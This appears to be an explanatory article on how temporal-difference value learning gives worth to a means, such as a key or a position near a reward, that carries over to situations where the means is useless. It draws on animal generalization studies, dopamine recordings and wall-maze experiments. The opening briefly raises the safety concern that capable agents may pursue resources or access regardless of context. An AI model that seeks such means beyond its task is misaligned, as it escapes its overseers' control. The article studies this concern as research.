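# How learned value for a means generalizes to situations where the means is useless

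## How a learned value function gives worth to a means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do from a numerical signal, the reward. The agent tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward, without being told which are right. Reward often arrives many steps after the actions that led to it, so many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Through this estimate, the agent comes to value things that only help it obtain reward. It can then value those things just as much in situations where they are useless. Researchers have seen versions of this effect in animals, game-playing programs and language models. It matters to AI safety because some people worry that capable agents will pursue general-purpose means, such as resources or access, regardless of the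 situation.

### A key and a chest

Suppose an agent plays a small game in which a key lies on the floor and a locked chest stands one step beyond it. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and nothing else gives a reward. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, and this game has three: empty-handed, holding the key, and standing at the chest with the key. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The key is a means, an object that gives no reward itself but helps the agent obtain reward in some contexts.

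Reward usually counts for less with each step of delay, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy. With γ = 0.9 and an agent that walks straight to the chest, standing at the chest is worth 1, holding the key is worth 0.9, and the start is worth 0.81.

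The value of 0.9 is correct, because an agent that holds the key in this game is one step from a reward. But value by definition depends on what follows, so the same key is worth exactly 0 in a room where every chest is already open. The context is the circumstance that decides whether the means is useful, which here is whether any locked chest remains.

### How worth moves from the chest back to the key

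The agent has to learn these numbers from play. It could wait until the game ends and then move each state's estimate towards the return that actually followed, a method that goes by the name of Monte Carlo. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After every step from a state s to a next state s′, with reward r along the way, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V is the current estimate and α (alpha) is the step size, the fraction of the error that one update removes. The target, r + γV(s′), includes V(s′), which is itself a learned estimate. Training one learned estimate toward a target that includes another is called bootstrapping.

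With all estimates at 0 and a step size of 0.5, the first trips go as follows.

| | Empty-handed | Key in hand | At the chest with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trip 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With TD, only the chest's estimate rises on the first trip, because the agent receives a reward only there. On the second trip the key's estimate rises too, although picking up the key still gives no reward, because the chest, the next state, now has an estimate of 0.5. The start's estimate first rises on the third trip. Monte Carlo would have raised all three estimates on the first trip, to 0.405 for the start, 0.45 for the key and 0.5 for the chest. Both methods end at the true values if the agent keeps one table entry per state, and Penedones and colleagues note that TD gets there faster.

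### A number without its reason

The agent ends up with a value of 0.9 stored for "key in hand", with no reference to a chest. This is cached instrumental value, which the agent stores for a means and later looks up without working out again what the means is for. Models of habit in the brain have the same structure. In the account that *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* builds on, the habitual system stores which action in a given situation is expected to give the higher final payoff, but not which state the action would lead to. As a result, it needs little computation but adapts slowly.

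Suppose somebody empties the chest overnight. An agent that plans by working forward through a model of what leads to what only needs to learn that the chest is empty, and its value for the key drops to 0 at once. The caching agent has to repeat the trip to update its values. On the first trip it finds nothing, and its estimate at the chest falls from 1 to 0.5, while the key's value stays at 0.9. On the second trip the key's value falls to 0.675, and on the third the start's value begins to fall. The values fall in the order in which they rose, one step further back per trip, and only if the agent keeps making the trip.

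Two works on human and animal choice describe the same limitation of cached values. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that these values are relatively stable but cannot adjust to changed circumstances without retraining. *Models of morality* explains that a system using them rates actions by how they turned out before, so it can recommend an action that usually does good but now does harm. Both points concern a change over time in a single state, not generalization between similar-looking situations.

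### From a table to features

Each update to a table changes only one entry. If the agent has never held the key in a room without locked chests, the entry for that situation keeps its starting value, whatever the agent learns elsewhere.

Tables don't work for large problems, though. A program that receives a game's screen as input will rarely get the same picture twice, and a table has no learned value for a new picture. So the designer replaces the table with a function that computes values, an approach called function approximation. The function computes a state's value from its features, which are properties of the situation that the learner represents and can attach value to. In the simplest case, each feature has a weight, and the value of a state is the sum of the weights of the features present. A neural network also computes values from parameters shared across states, but it learns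 its own features.

A single update shows the difference. Suppose each state has three features: whether the agent holds a key, whether the room has a locked chest, and whether all chests in the room are open. In state A, the agent holds a key and the room has a locked chest, so the features are (1, 1, 0). In state B, the agent holds a key and all the chests are open, so the features are (1, 0, 1). All weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The agent visits A, opens the chest, and receives a reward of 1, and the game ends.

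The estimate for A was 0, so the error is 1. The update adds 0.5 × 1 to the weight of every feature present in A, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0). A now has the correct value, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The update also gives B, which the agent has never visited, an incorrect value of 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. A table would have left B at 0.

Learning in one situation has changed the estimate in another, which is what generalization means here. The size of the change depends on how much the features of the two situations overlap. The feature vectors of A and B have an inner product of 1, and B's estimate rose by half of that times the error. For neural networks, the corresponding quantity is the inner product of the gradients at two states, which *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) describes as the usual first-order measure of interference.

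This generalization is usually useful, because new situations tend to resemble old ones. A key that opened a chest in one room will probably open one in the next, and an agent that gave every unfamiliar room a value of 0 would have to learn the use of keys again each time. The estimate for B is wrong because B has the shared feature but the key has no use there.

A visit to B corrects the estimate. The agent gets nothing there, and the error of −0.5 takes 0.25 off the weight of each of B's features. B's estimate falls to 0, but A's also falls, to 0.75, because both places include the key. Another visit to A raises both estimates again. If the visits alternate for long enough, the weights settle at (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), so that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The agent has learned to respond differently to similar situations because their outcomes differ, which psychologists call discrimination.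 Yet the key's own weight is still 1/3, so the agent would assign a value of 1/3 to a third place with a key and no chests, even though its estimates for A and B are now exactly right.

More experience does not always correct the value given to a useless means. Suppose the only features are "key", "locked chest" and a constant, and the agent visits all four combinations of key and chest equally often. It gets a reward of 1 only when both are present. No sum of separate weights can reproduce that pattern, and the best fit permanently gives a key without a chest a value of 0.25. Adding a feature for the combination itself fixes this. A designer can supply that feature, or a network may learn it.

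### Three ways for value to end up in the wrong place

The key in the room of open chests got its value through a feature that this situation shares with one where the key is useful. This can happen even when every training target is correct, as the reward of 1 was in the example. The learner's representations of the two situations only need to overlap somewhat.

Bootstrapping can also spread error to states that may look nothing like A. Once B has a wrong estimate, TD learning uses it in the target for the state that leads to B, and the error then passes to the state before that. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation when it starts from a poor fit at a sharp boundary between high and low values. Monte Carlo training has the same poor fit at the boundary but does not pass the error back in this way, so comparing the two methods on the same data helps to distinguish bootstrapped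 error from error caused by resemblance alone.

Finally, a value function returns a number for every input, including states and actions for which it has no data. That number may be high only because no data ever corrected it. This kind of extrapolation error can occur even if the overvalued thing was never useful. State B before its first visit is a mixed case, because it had no data either, but its 0.5 came from a feature that the chest had made valuable.

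In a trained network the three causes usually occur together, and an inflated value alone is not enough to identify its source. They have different remedies. Better features help when the network confuses situations that only seem alike, and training on actual returns stops errors from passing from one estimate to another. Missing data can be handled by visiting the situations that lack data or by deliberately assigning them low values.

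### From a stored number to a want

When a means serves many ends, credit accumulates on the features that the successful occasions share. In the linear example, suppose a key is useful in n contexts, with a reward of 1 in each, and useless in m others, with a reward of 0, and each context has a feature of its own. A learner that starts from zero weights and trains until every estimate is right ends with a weight of n/(n + m + 1) on the key. With no useless contexts, that is 1/2 for one useful context and 9/10 for nine. The agent will give the key this same value in a setting where nothing else is familiar. So the more general the means, the less its learned worth depends on context, and the agent may end up pursuing it whether or not it serves any end at the time. This is context-free wanting, where "wanting" is shorthand for a pattern of choice.

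The formula also gives the main reason for doubt. Adding nine contexts in which the key is useless lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.47, and adding more would lower it further. The formula does not apply to a network that learns a feature for "key with something left to open". Experiments are needed to show whether real training includes such varied contexts and whether real networks learn such features.

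An inflated value also doesn't always change what the agent does. The agent chooses by comparing options, so adding 0.5 to all of them has no effect on its choice. If the agent can go left to state B or right to a coin worth 0.4, B's false value of 0.5, discounted by one step to 0.45, beats the coin, and the agent goes left and gets no reward. If the coin is worth 0.6, the agent goes right, and an observer can't tell from its behaviour that B's value is wrong.

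A related but separate failure lies in the reward function rather than the value estimate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies assistants that infer a person's goals. In its opening example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables and has to work out whether she likes them or wants something they lead to. If it gets this wrong, the reward function it infers confuses the reward of a state with its value. Marklund and colleagues construct a simple example in which even slight confusion of the two leads to very poor results by the person's true reward. The example shows that this can happen in certain environments, not that it is common.

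The key game shows how this could happen. Suppose the inferred reward function gives a reward of 0.2 for every step the agent holds the key, and opening the chest still gives 1 and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, holding the key forever has a value of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent never opens the chest. More experience won't change this, because the agent's estimates are correct for the reward it has. By contrast, experience can correct a value function that overvalues the key, because the estimate falls when the expected reward doesn't come.

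How much an experiment or observation supports the claim therefore depends on four questions. The first is what carried the value, which could be a shared feature, a bootstrapped error, a gap in the data, or something else, such as a habit of action that involves no value estimate. The second is whether the thing was ever a real means. If it wasn't, the case is one of plain error, and we learn little from it about means in particular. The third is whether behaviour changed, or only a number inside the learner. The fourth is what corrected the error, if anything did. An error that survives long training in contexts where the means is plainly useless would be much better evidence for context-free wanting than one that disappears after a few fruitless visits, which is a by-product of learning.

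## Stimulus generalization in pigeons and dopamine neurons

Pavlov saw learned value generalize in dogs. They salivated at a bell that had come before food, and Shepard (1987) recounts that they also salivated at other sounds, more strongly the closer the pitch was to the bell's. Psychologists call this stimulus generalization. Good measurements took another half century, and many of the best came from pigeons.

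### Pecking at the wrong colour

In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck at a small patch of yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm). Food followed only some of the pecks. Pigeons trained this way keep pecking for a long time after the food stops, so the experimenters could then show them a series of colours without feeding them.

The pigeons pecked most at 550 nm, and their pecking rate fell as the colour moved further from it in either direction. The curve of pecking rate against wavelength is a generalization gradient. According to *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, a wide curve means that the animal treats many stimuli alike, and a steep one means that it separates them sharply.

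A gradient doesn't show whether a bird pecks at a neighbouring colour because it fails to see the difference or because it sees the difference and pecks anyway in case there is food. Jenkins and Harrison found evidence in 1960 that pigeons may respond alike to stimuli they can tell apart. They rewarded one group for pecking while a 1000-hertz tone sounded all the time. When they changed the pitch, these birds kept pecking at much the same rate, so the gradient was almost flat. Other birds got food when the tone sounded and none when it was silent. *Searching for nothing* describes how these birds pecked fast at pitches close to 1000 hertz and more slowly the further the pitch was from it. Pigeons can evidently hear differences in pitch, but the birds with the constant tone had no reason to use them.

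The additive features of the key game account for this fairly well. The lit key, the box and the tone share the credit for the food. If the light is much more noticeable than the tone, it gets most of the credit, so changing the pitch removes very little value. Later experimenters replicated the flat gradient and traced it to the lit key. When the pigeons also get periods of silence without food, the key and the box are present whether or not food comes, so their weights have to fall to 0 and the tone ends up with all the value.

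An agent that has only held keys in rooms with locked chests is like the birds trained with the constant tone. A locked chest was always present, so the agent never had to learn to take it into account.

Discrimination can take many trials. Pavlov gave a dog food after a luminous circle and nothing after a luminous square. At first the dog salivated at both, but with enough training it salivated only at the circle. In simulation, *SSCC TD*, a TD model that represents compounds of cues as well as single cues, also responds weakly to both shapes early on and later only to the circle.

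### A peak where no food ever came

Hanson reported in 1959 that pigeons trained to tell two similar colours apart, with food at one and none at the other, peck most at a third colour. This effect, called the peak shift, occurs at a colour beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

Stevenson (1966), in *Stimulus generalization*, trained 24 pigeons with food at 550 nm and no food at 574 nm, then tested them without food. Birds tested with colours around 550 nm pecked most at 538 and 544 nm, rather than at 550 nm. Birds tested with colours around 574 nm pecked least at 586 nm, rather than at 574 nm.

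The usual explanation, which *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* also gives, is that reward builds a bell-shaped hill of excitation around one wavelength, while training not to respond builds a hill of inhibition around the other. The animal responds to the difference between them. Some arithmetic shows that this is enough. Give both hills a standard deviation of 20 nm and choose their heights so that the value is 1 at 550 nm and 0 at 574 nm, exactly right for what the bird has experienced:

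V(x) = 1.31 e^(−(x − 550)²/800) − 0.64 e^(−(x − 574)²/800)

This curve peaks at about 1.05 near 545 nm and is lowest, at about −0.29, near 590 nm. The 20 nm is an illustrative assumption, so the rough agreement with Stevenson's birds only shows that ordinary overlap can produce the shift. As in the key game, the estimates are correct at both trained points but wrong at another, though here the untried colour ends up with a higher value than the rewarded one.

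Shepard looked for a general form behind the many gradients that experimenters had collected. He proposed that the tendency to generalize from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

The constant k sets how steeply the tendency falls. The distance is psychological, based on how alike the stimuli seem to the animal rather than on a physical scale such as wavelength.

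Shepard derived the law by treating generalization as a guess about which colours are rewarded. He assumed that a rewarded colour belongs to a stretch of rewarded colours whose length the animal doesn't know. If the length is s, a colour at distance d falls within the same stretch with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if s is shorter than d. Averaging over the lengths that the animal considers possible gives a curve close to an exponential for a wide range of assumptions about those lengths. On this view, pecking at a neighbouring colour is reasonable under uncertainty, even though it will sometimes go unrewarded.

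### Dopamine neurons and pictures that never pay

Recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain reveal more about an animal's estimate of reward than pecking does. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews recordings from single neurons in awake monkeys. Unexpected food or drink excites 75 to 80% of these neurons within a tenth of a second. A fully predicted reward produces no response, and a reward that is worse than predicted lowers their firing. This pattern resembles the error that drives a TD update. As the monkey learns, the burst moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it, because the cue now raises the estimate. The size of the burst at a cue therefore roughly measures how much that cue raised the expected reward.

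On that interpretation, the neurons overvalue cues that don't predict reward. In tasks where three of four stimuli were rewarded, between 25 and 63% of neurons also responded to the fourth. In a task with fewer rewarded stimuli, only 1% responded to an unrewarded one. Schultz argues that this difference rules out a purely sensory response, because a picture looks the same whether or not the other pictures are rewarded.

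These responses are also smaller and shorter than those to cues that predict reward, and a dip in firing often follows them. The burst is consistent with a quick, generalized estimate of value, and the dip with a correction once the animal has identified the stimulus. Cues for delayed rewards produce a similar two-part response. The early part hardly changes with the length of the delay, while the later part shrinks as the delay grows, as an accurate estimate of value should.

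Kobayashi and Schultz (2014), in *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli*, tested whether the surroundings produce these responses. They gave monkeys drops of juice, a bright picture that filled the screen, or a small picture. Each followed its own visual cue on some trials and came without warning on others. The monkeys had seen both pictures thousands of times, never paired with juice.

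The experimenters then separated the pictures from the juice progressively across three conditions. In the mixed condition, all six kinds of trial came in an irregular order against one background, and a third of the trials brought juice. In the blocked condition, the same six kinds came in runs of 10 to 20 trials each. In the separated condition, each outcome also had its own background, and the experimenters removed the juice spout while they showed the pictures. The table gives the share of neurons that responded, out of 33 in the mixed condition and 31 in each of the others.

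| Stimulus | Mixed | Blocked | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, without warning | 91% | 71% | 81% |
| Large picture, without warning | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Small picture, without warning | 42% | 10% | 3% |
| Cue for juice | 79% | 65% | 74% |
| Cue for the large picture | 55% | 26% | 3% |
| Cue for the small picture | 36% | 6% | 3% |

Responses to juice and its cue stayed strong throughout. Responses to everything else fell at each step or were already near zero by the blocked condition. The pictures never changed, so the surroundings must have caused the drop.

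The blocked data come from one monkey and the mixed and separated data from two others, so a difference between animals could account for part of the table's middle column. The comparison between the mixed and separated conditions is much more secure because it uses the same two monkeys. But the order of trials, the background and the spout all changed together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

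The inflated dopamine signal also had little visible effect on choice. When choosing between cues, the monkeys took juice over a picture more than 90% of the time. When both options included the same juice, adding a picture to one did not affect their choice, so they showed no measurable liking for the picture even though it triggered a burst of dopamine.

### Why an unrewarded picture excites the neurons

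Kobayashi and Schultz favour an explanation called pseudoconditioning, in which juice gives value to the whole setting and anything that happens there gains some of that value, even if it was never paired with juice. Kobayashi and Schultz also allow for a related explanation, in which the background picture becomes a cue for juice and the other pictures gain some of its value.

The spillover fits the TD reading only if the picture's arrival raises the value estimate further. A background that is always on screen has already raised the estimate before the picture appears, so it can't produce a burst by itself. In the mixed condition, the picture's arrival plausibly does raise it, because an event there often means that juice is near.

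Physical salience, the intensity of a stimulus, explains only some of the responses. Bright and loud stimuli excite dopamine neurons, and the large picture still excited 23% of them in the separated condition. But the large picture's brightness and size were the same in all three conditions, and in the mixed condition the neurons responded about as strongly to the small picture as to the large one.

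Older work gives good evidence that dopamine neurons generalize between stimuli that resemble each other, as with the shared features in the key game. Schultz describes an experiment in which monkeys learned that one stimulus predicted a reward and another predicted an unpleasant event, such as a puff of air. When both stimuli were of the same sense, 65% of neurons responded to the one that predicted the unpleasant event. When one was visual and the other was a sound, 11% did. Kobayashi and Schultz think resemblance is an unlikely explanation in their own experiment, because juice and pictures reach the monkey through different senses. But this doesn't rule it out, because the cue for juice was itself a picture, the same size as the small picture, and in the mixed condition the two came in the same irregular series.

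Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan suggested another possibility, that the animal is briefly unsure which stimulus it has seen. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) simulates this with an agent made of many small learners, each with its own guess about the current state and its own value estimates. Two cues look alike at first, and only one leads to reward. When either cue appears, about half of the learners guess that it is the rewarded one and the rest guess that it is the other.

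Suppose that the state after the rewarded cue is worth 1, the waiting period is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Either cue then produces an average error of +0.5, which is the burst. After the unrewarded cue, the learners that guessed wrong return to the waiting state a moment later, producing an average error of −0.5, which is the dip. After the rewarded cue, the learners that guessed wrong move to the state worth 1, so the positive signal lasts longer.

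On the shared-feature account, the animal has stored the wrong value for the picture, and repeated disappointment should gradually correct it. On the uncertainty account, every stored value may be right, but the animal looks up the wrong one, and it will keep doing so at each new viewing, however long the training lasts, until it can tell the stimuli apart at first glance. Kobayashi and Schultz found no decline over successive trials, even with pictures that the monkeys had seen thousands of times. This favours the uncertainty account but isn't decisive, because a learner with too few features can also settle on a permanently wrong value, as the key game showed.

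A test with omitted outcomes supports the same conclusion. Kobayashi and Schultz followed a cue with juice on 75% of trials, and the neurons' firing dipped when the juice didn't come. When they did the same with the large picture, there was no clear dip. So whatever caused the burst at the picture had not left a lasting expectation of reward.

They suggest that a fast, undiscriminating response is useful because an animal that starts towards every possible reward reaches the real ones sooner and can stop if it is wrong. This is a mild case of context-free wanting, since the overvaluation lasts a fraction of a second and is corrected before the animal commits itself.

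### What happens when the correction fails

The correction may depend on a different mechanism from the one that spreads the value. *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* (Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) builds on experiments by members of the same group on the mouse striatum, the main target of dopamine. The striatum has two main classes of cell. Cells with D1 dopamine receptors respond to bursts of dopamine, and cells with D2 receptors respond to dips. The two classes had different roles in generalization and discrimination. Methamphetamine, which can cause psychosis in people, impaired discrimination in the mice.

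Fujita and colleagues turned this into a value network with separate stores for positive and negative value. Better-than-expected outcomes change only the positive store, and worse-than-expected outcomes change only the negative one. The value estimate is the difference between the two stores. The network's first layer is fixed and gives similar codes to nearby positions, so learning at one position immediately spreads to its neighbours.

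In simulated mazes where hitting a wall was penalized, this agent found rewards faster and avoided walls earlier in training than agents that did not generalize. The group then switched off learning in the negative store and added noise to the first layer. After repeatedly seeking rewards, the agent developed abnormal values.

In the key game, the same damage would keep the key's value in a room of open chests at a false 0.5 however often the agent visited, because only disappointment can lower it. An agent that learns poorly from disappointment can therefore overvalue a useless means for a long time, even if it has no unusual tendency to generalize.

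Dopamine also seems to affect how widely people generalize. Kahnt and Tobler (2016), in *Dopamine regulates stimulus generalization in the human hippocampus*, taught volunteers that one tilted pattern paid 20 cents half the time and that another, 12 degrees away, never paid. The next day, 25 of them took amisulpride, a drug that blocks D2 receptors, and 21 took a placebo. Both groups then said, without feedback, whether each of 15 new tilts was the one that had paid.

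Like the pigeons, the volunteers showed a peak shift, responding most strongly to a tilt that had never been rewarded. The drug narrowed the gradient. In the model that Kahnt and Tobler fitted, the excitatory hill was about 18 wide with the drug and 25 with the placebo. In a separate test, the drug did not improve people's ability to see differences in tilt. The effect is modest. No single point on the two gradients differed significantly between the groups, and the difference in width only just passed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.035).

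In the same data, bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves fitted the responses better than the exponential curves Shepard's law predicts. This doesn't refute the law, because the model used degrees of tilt as its distance, while Shepard's law is about psychological distance.

The volunteers took the drug after they had learned, so it could not have changed what they stored on the first day. Kahnt and Tobler conclude that at least part of generalization happens when a person looks up a value. This complicates the idea that training fixes a cached value, because the same stored experience can then lead to broad or narrow generalization depending on the learner's state.

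Blocking D2 receptors made people generalize less, which seems to conflict with the work on mice, where impaired learning in D2 cells should cause too much generalization. The two findings probably concern different stages. Fujita and colleagues model learning from disappointments, whereas Kahnt and Tobler changed how people retrieved learned values afterwards, and they trace the effects to the hippocampus rather than the striatum. No published comparison appears to have run both manipulations in one species on one task.

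### A cue is not a means

In all these experiments, value, or a response that looks like value, spreads to stimuli that were never paired with reward. None of them shows an animal seeking a means that has become useless. For the pigeon, the colour is a cue for when pecking will produce food. The bird doesn't have to obtain the colour or give anything up for it. Pecking gets the food, and a bird that pecks at 544 nm may only be repeating a habit because the light resembles the one it was trained on.

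Animals can generalize approach from one colour to others without any reward. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, experimenters hatched chicks in darkness, kept them with a coloured circle for a day, and then tested whether they would approach it or another colour from the same range. The chicks became attached through exposure, not food, so a gradient of approach does not prove that an animal has learned a reward value for a colour.

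The pictures in the dopamine experiments are even less like means, because they never helped the monkeys get juice and the monkeys didn't choose them. A closer parallel would be an animal that works for an object, such as a token it can exchange for food, and keeps working for it where no exchange is possible. The animal would have to put in some effort or give up food to get the object. A peck during a test without food takes almost no effort, and the pigeon has no other reward to lose by pecking.

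## A simulated room with a wall: value spreading between states that look alike

A position can be a means to a reward, just as a key can. An agent has to move to the position, whereas a pigeon doesn't have to fetch a colour. Being close to a reward gives the agent nothing in itself and helps only if the agent can walk the rest of the way, so it is useless when a wall blocks the path. In 2018, Penedones and colleagues simulated a room with a wall and compared the values that a neural network learned on the two sides.

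### Two rooms and one reward

A wall without a door divides a floor of 400 by 300 units into two rooms. The lower room contains a circle with a radius of 10 units that gives a reward of 30, and the upper room is empty. The agent takes steps of 20 units in random directions. Its state is its position (x, y), from which a small network computes a value.

Penedones and colleagues recorded 100 random walks of up to 2,000 steps from random starting points. They trained the network on these walks with γ = 0.99, once with Monte Carlo regression, which fits the observed returns, and once with TD learning. To get the true values, they simulated 1,000 more walks from every point of a grid and averaged the returns. The true value is 0 everywhere in the upper room because no walk that starts there can reach the reward. The training data include walks in that room, all of which earned nothing.

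With Monte Carlo, the network overestimated values only in a narrow strip of the upper room along the wall, but with TD the overestimates extended far beyond that strip. TD's values in the lower room also seemed too low, which suggests that the upper room's zeros spread into it. On an S-shaped map with two walls, TD overestimated the middle corridor, where the true value is close to 0, because value spread in across both walls.

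Both methods misestimate values near the wall for the same reason. Two points directly across the wall from each other have almost the same coordinates but very different true values, and a network's output tends to change smoothly with its input. With limited size and data, the network gives both points values somewhere in between, so its estimates just above the wall are too high.

Only TD then spreads the error further, which is the leakage propagation described earlier. A point deep in the upper room has a target of 0 under Monte Carlo, but its TD target includes some of the error from the strip.

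### How far the error travels

Penedones and colleagues worked out the size of this effect in a simplified one-dimensional version. The states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which represent distance from the wall. From any state s above 0, the agent moves to s + 1 with probability p and to s − 1 with probability q = 1 − p. From state 0 it always moves to state 1. The probability p is below 0.5, so the agent keeps drifting back to the wall. There is no reward anywhere, so every true value is 0.

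The only flaw is that the estimate at state 0 is stuck at some number α above 0, because the network cannot fit that spot and the rich states across the wall at the same time. Every other state has its own estimate, which training can set freely. TD stops changing these estimates, on average, when each one equals its target:

v(s) = γ [p v(s + 1) + q v(s − 1)]

Suppose the solution shrinks by a constant factor r with each step, so that v(s) is proportional to rˢ. Substituting this and dividing by rˢ⁻¹ gives a quadratic equation:

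pγr² − r + qγ = 0

Its two roots multiply to q/p, which is more than 1, and one of them is below 1 while the other is above. With the larger root, estimates would grow without limit as the distance increases. TD can't reach such a solution from a bounded starting point, because an average of bounded estimates, times γ, stays within the same bounds. That leaves the smaller root, and the stuck estimate at state 0 fixes the scale:

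v(s) = α rˢ, with r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

For p = 0.4, q = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the square root is 0.243 and r is 0.757/0.792, or about 0.956. The table shows how much of the error at the wall remains at two distances.

| Discount factor γ | r | Left after 10 steps | Left after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.956 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 95% | 86% |

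Monte Carlo would leave the error at state 0 and set the value of every other state to 0. Errors spread further when the agent gives more weight to distant rewards (a larger γ) or heads straight for the wall. On a straight path r equals γ, so at γ = 0.99, 90% of the error remains after ten steps.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, so more experience in the empty room doesn't remove the false value while the estimate at the wall stays wrong. In the earlier example of the emptied chest, a few fruitless trips were enough to remove it. The result here depends heavily on the estimate being stuck. If training could set the value of state 0 freely, TD would lower it to 0 along with the values of the other states.

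A result by Yann Ollivier explains why TD leaves such a large error. For walks like these, in which each step is as common as its reverse, TD minimizes the error in the values, weighted by 1 − γ, plus the error in the differences between neighbouring values, weighted by γ. At γ = 0.99, the differences get 99% of the weight. A room with the same false value everywhere has no error in its differences, so the false value adds little to the total that TD minimizes.

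General theory only loosely bounds the damage. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy bounded how many times larger TD's error can be than the smallest error the function allows. A sharper form of their bound is 1/√(1 − γ²), or 7.1 at γ = 0.99. In the chain with p = 0.4, the actual factor is 2.2 when errors are weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Penedones and colleagues point out that the bound does not itself imply leakage, because it also holds for a similar update rule that doesn't leak.

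The agent walked at random in both rooms regardless of the network's estimates, so the experiment shows that the values were wrong but not that they would change behaviour. An agent that chose its steps by these estimates would probably walk toward the wall, since the false value rises in that direction. Ten steps from the wall, with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, its estimate is 0.64, so it would pass up a guaranteed reward of 0.5 to keep walking. With γ = 0.9, its estimate is 0.045, so it would take the reward.

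Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, built systems of two and three states in which TD starts from the best policy and ends at a worse one, because it fits the states' values rather than their order. They found the same problem in backgammon.

### Moving the two sides apart

If value leaks across a wall because the points on either side have similar coordinates, better coordinates should help. Penedones and colleagues first tested this with coordinates they designed by hand. They stretched the S-shaped map so that the corridors on either side of each wall lay far apart, then trained the value network on the new coordinates. The estimates now changed sharply at the walls, the leakage disappeared, and the error fell greatly, most of all for TD.

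That test used knowledge of where the walls were. The group then tried to learn suitable representations from the recorded walks alone, without rewards. They wanted points that look alike but lie many steps apart to end up far apart in the representation.

One version trained a network to predict how many steps separate two points. The examples were pairs from the same walk, sorted into ranges by the time between them, and pairs from different walks, which counted as very far apart. The network's inner layers then became the new representation on which the value estimate was trained. This lowered TD's error significantly, though by less than the hand-made map did.

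The other version used successor features, which here are the agent's expected future coordinates, with nearer times counting for more. A walk that starts just above the wall can only move away from it upwards, and one that starts just below can only move away downwards, so the two points have clearly different successor features even though their coordinates are close. Using these features also lowered the error significantly. The group had to learn them with Monte Carlo, because with TD they would have spread across the wall as the values did.

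Penedones and colleagues don't claim that either method would work for complex inputs such as images, where a learned representation might discard something important. Both methods separate states that are far apart in time, but a means can become useless in a single step. For example, an agent may hold a key both in front of the last locked chest and just after opening it. These two states are close in time, so a representation built on time would keep them close, and only the difference in reward would push their values apart.

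Another remedy is to bootstrap less and leave the representation unchanged. Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates*, start from the fact that TD is useful because it pools data. Suppose ten routes pass through one shared state on the way to a random reward. After 100 episodes, Monte Carlo has about ten returns for each route. TD uses all 100 returns to estimate the shared state's value and passes that estimate back to every route, so the variance of its estimates is ten times smaller. But if the network's value for the shared state is wrong, TD passes that error back too. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error in the shared state's value is fixed at 0.2, TD would be more accurate up to 225 episodes and Monte Carlo after that.

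Their method chooses between TD and Monte Carlo estimates at each state. It trains three networks on actual returns and uses their disagreement to set a range of plausible values. If the TD target falls within the range, the method uses it; otherwise, it uses the middle of the range. On maps with walls, it did nearly as well as Monte Carlo when there were many walks and benefited from TD when there were few.

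On four Atari games, plain TD did well at every amount of data, and the adaptive method came close to it. So leakage was not a dominant problem in those games, at least for the average error, though there could still be large errors in a few places.

### Any pair of states

A wall makes the effect easy to draw, but the network has no notion of a wall. It has only weights that all states share. The gradient of V at a state is a list with one number for each weight, giving how much the estimate there would change if that weight rose slightly. When the learner updates state s with step size α and error δ, it changes each weight by αδ times that weight's entry in the gradient at s. To a first approximation, the estimate at another state s′ then changes by

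ΔV(s′) ≈ αδ ∇V(s) · ∇V(s′)

where the dot stands for the inner product, the measure of interference. For two different states in a table it is 0, and in the key game it was the overlap between the two lists of features.

The formula does not depend on whether s and s′ are close in space or time, or whether the agent can get from one to the other. The inner product depends on the network's current weights, which change during training, so interference rises and falls as the network learns.

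In TD, s′ may also be the state that supplies the target for s, in which case an update at s moves its own target. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a related effect by treating a later state's estimate as a constant during the update. Otherwise, because the weights are shared, that estimate's gradient would add a term to the update at s that a tabular update doesn't have. This removes the part of the update aimed at changing the target, but the target can still move because the weights are shared.

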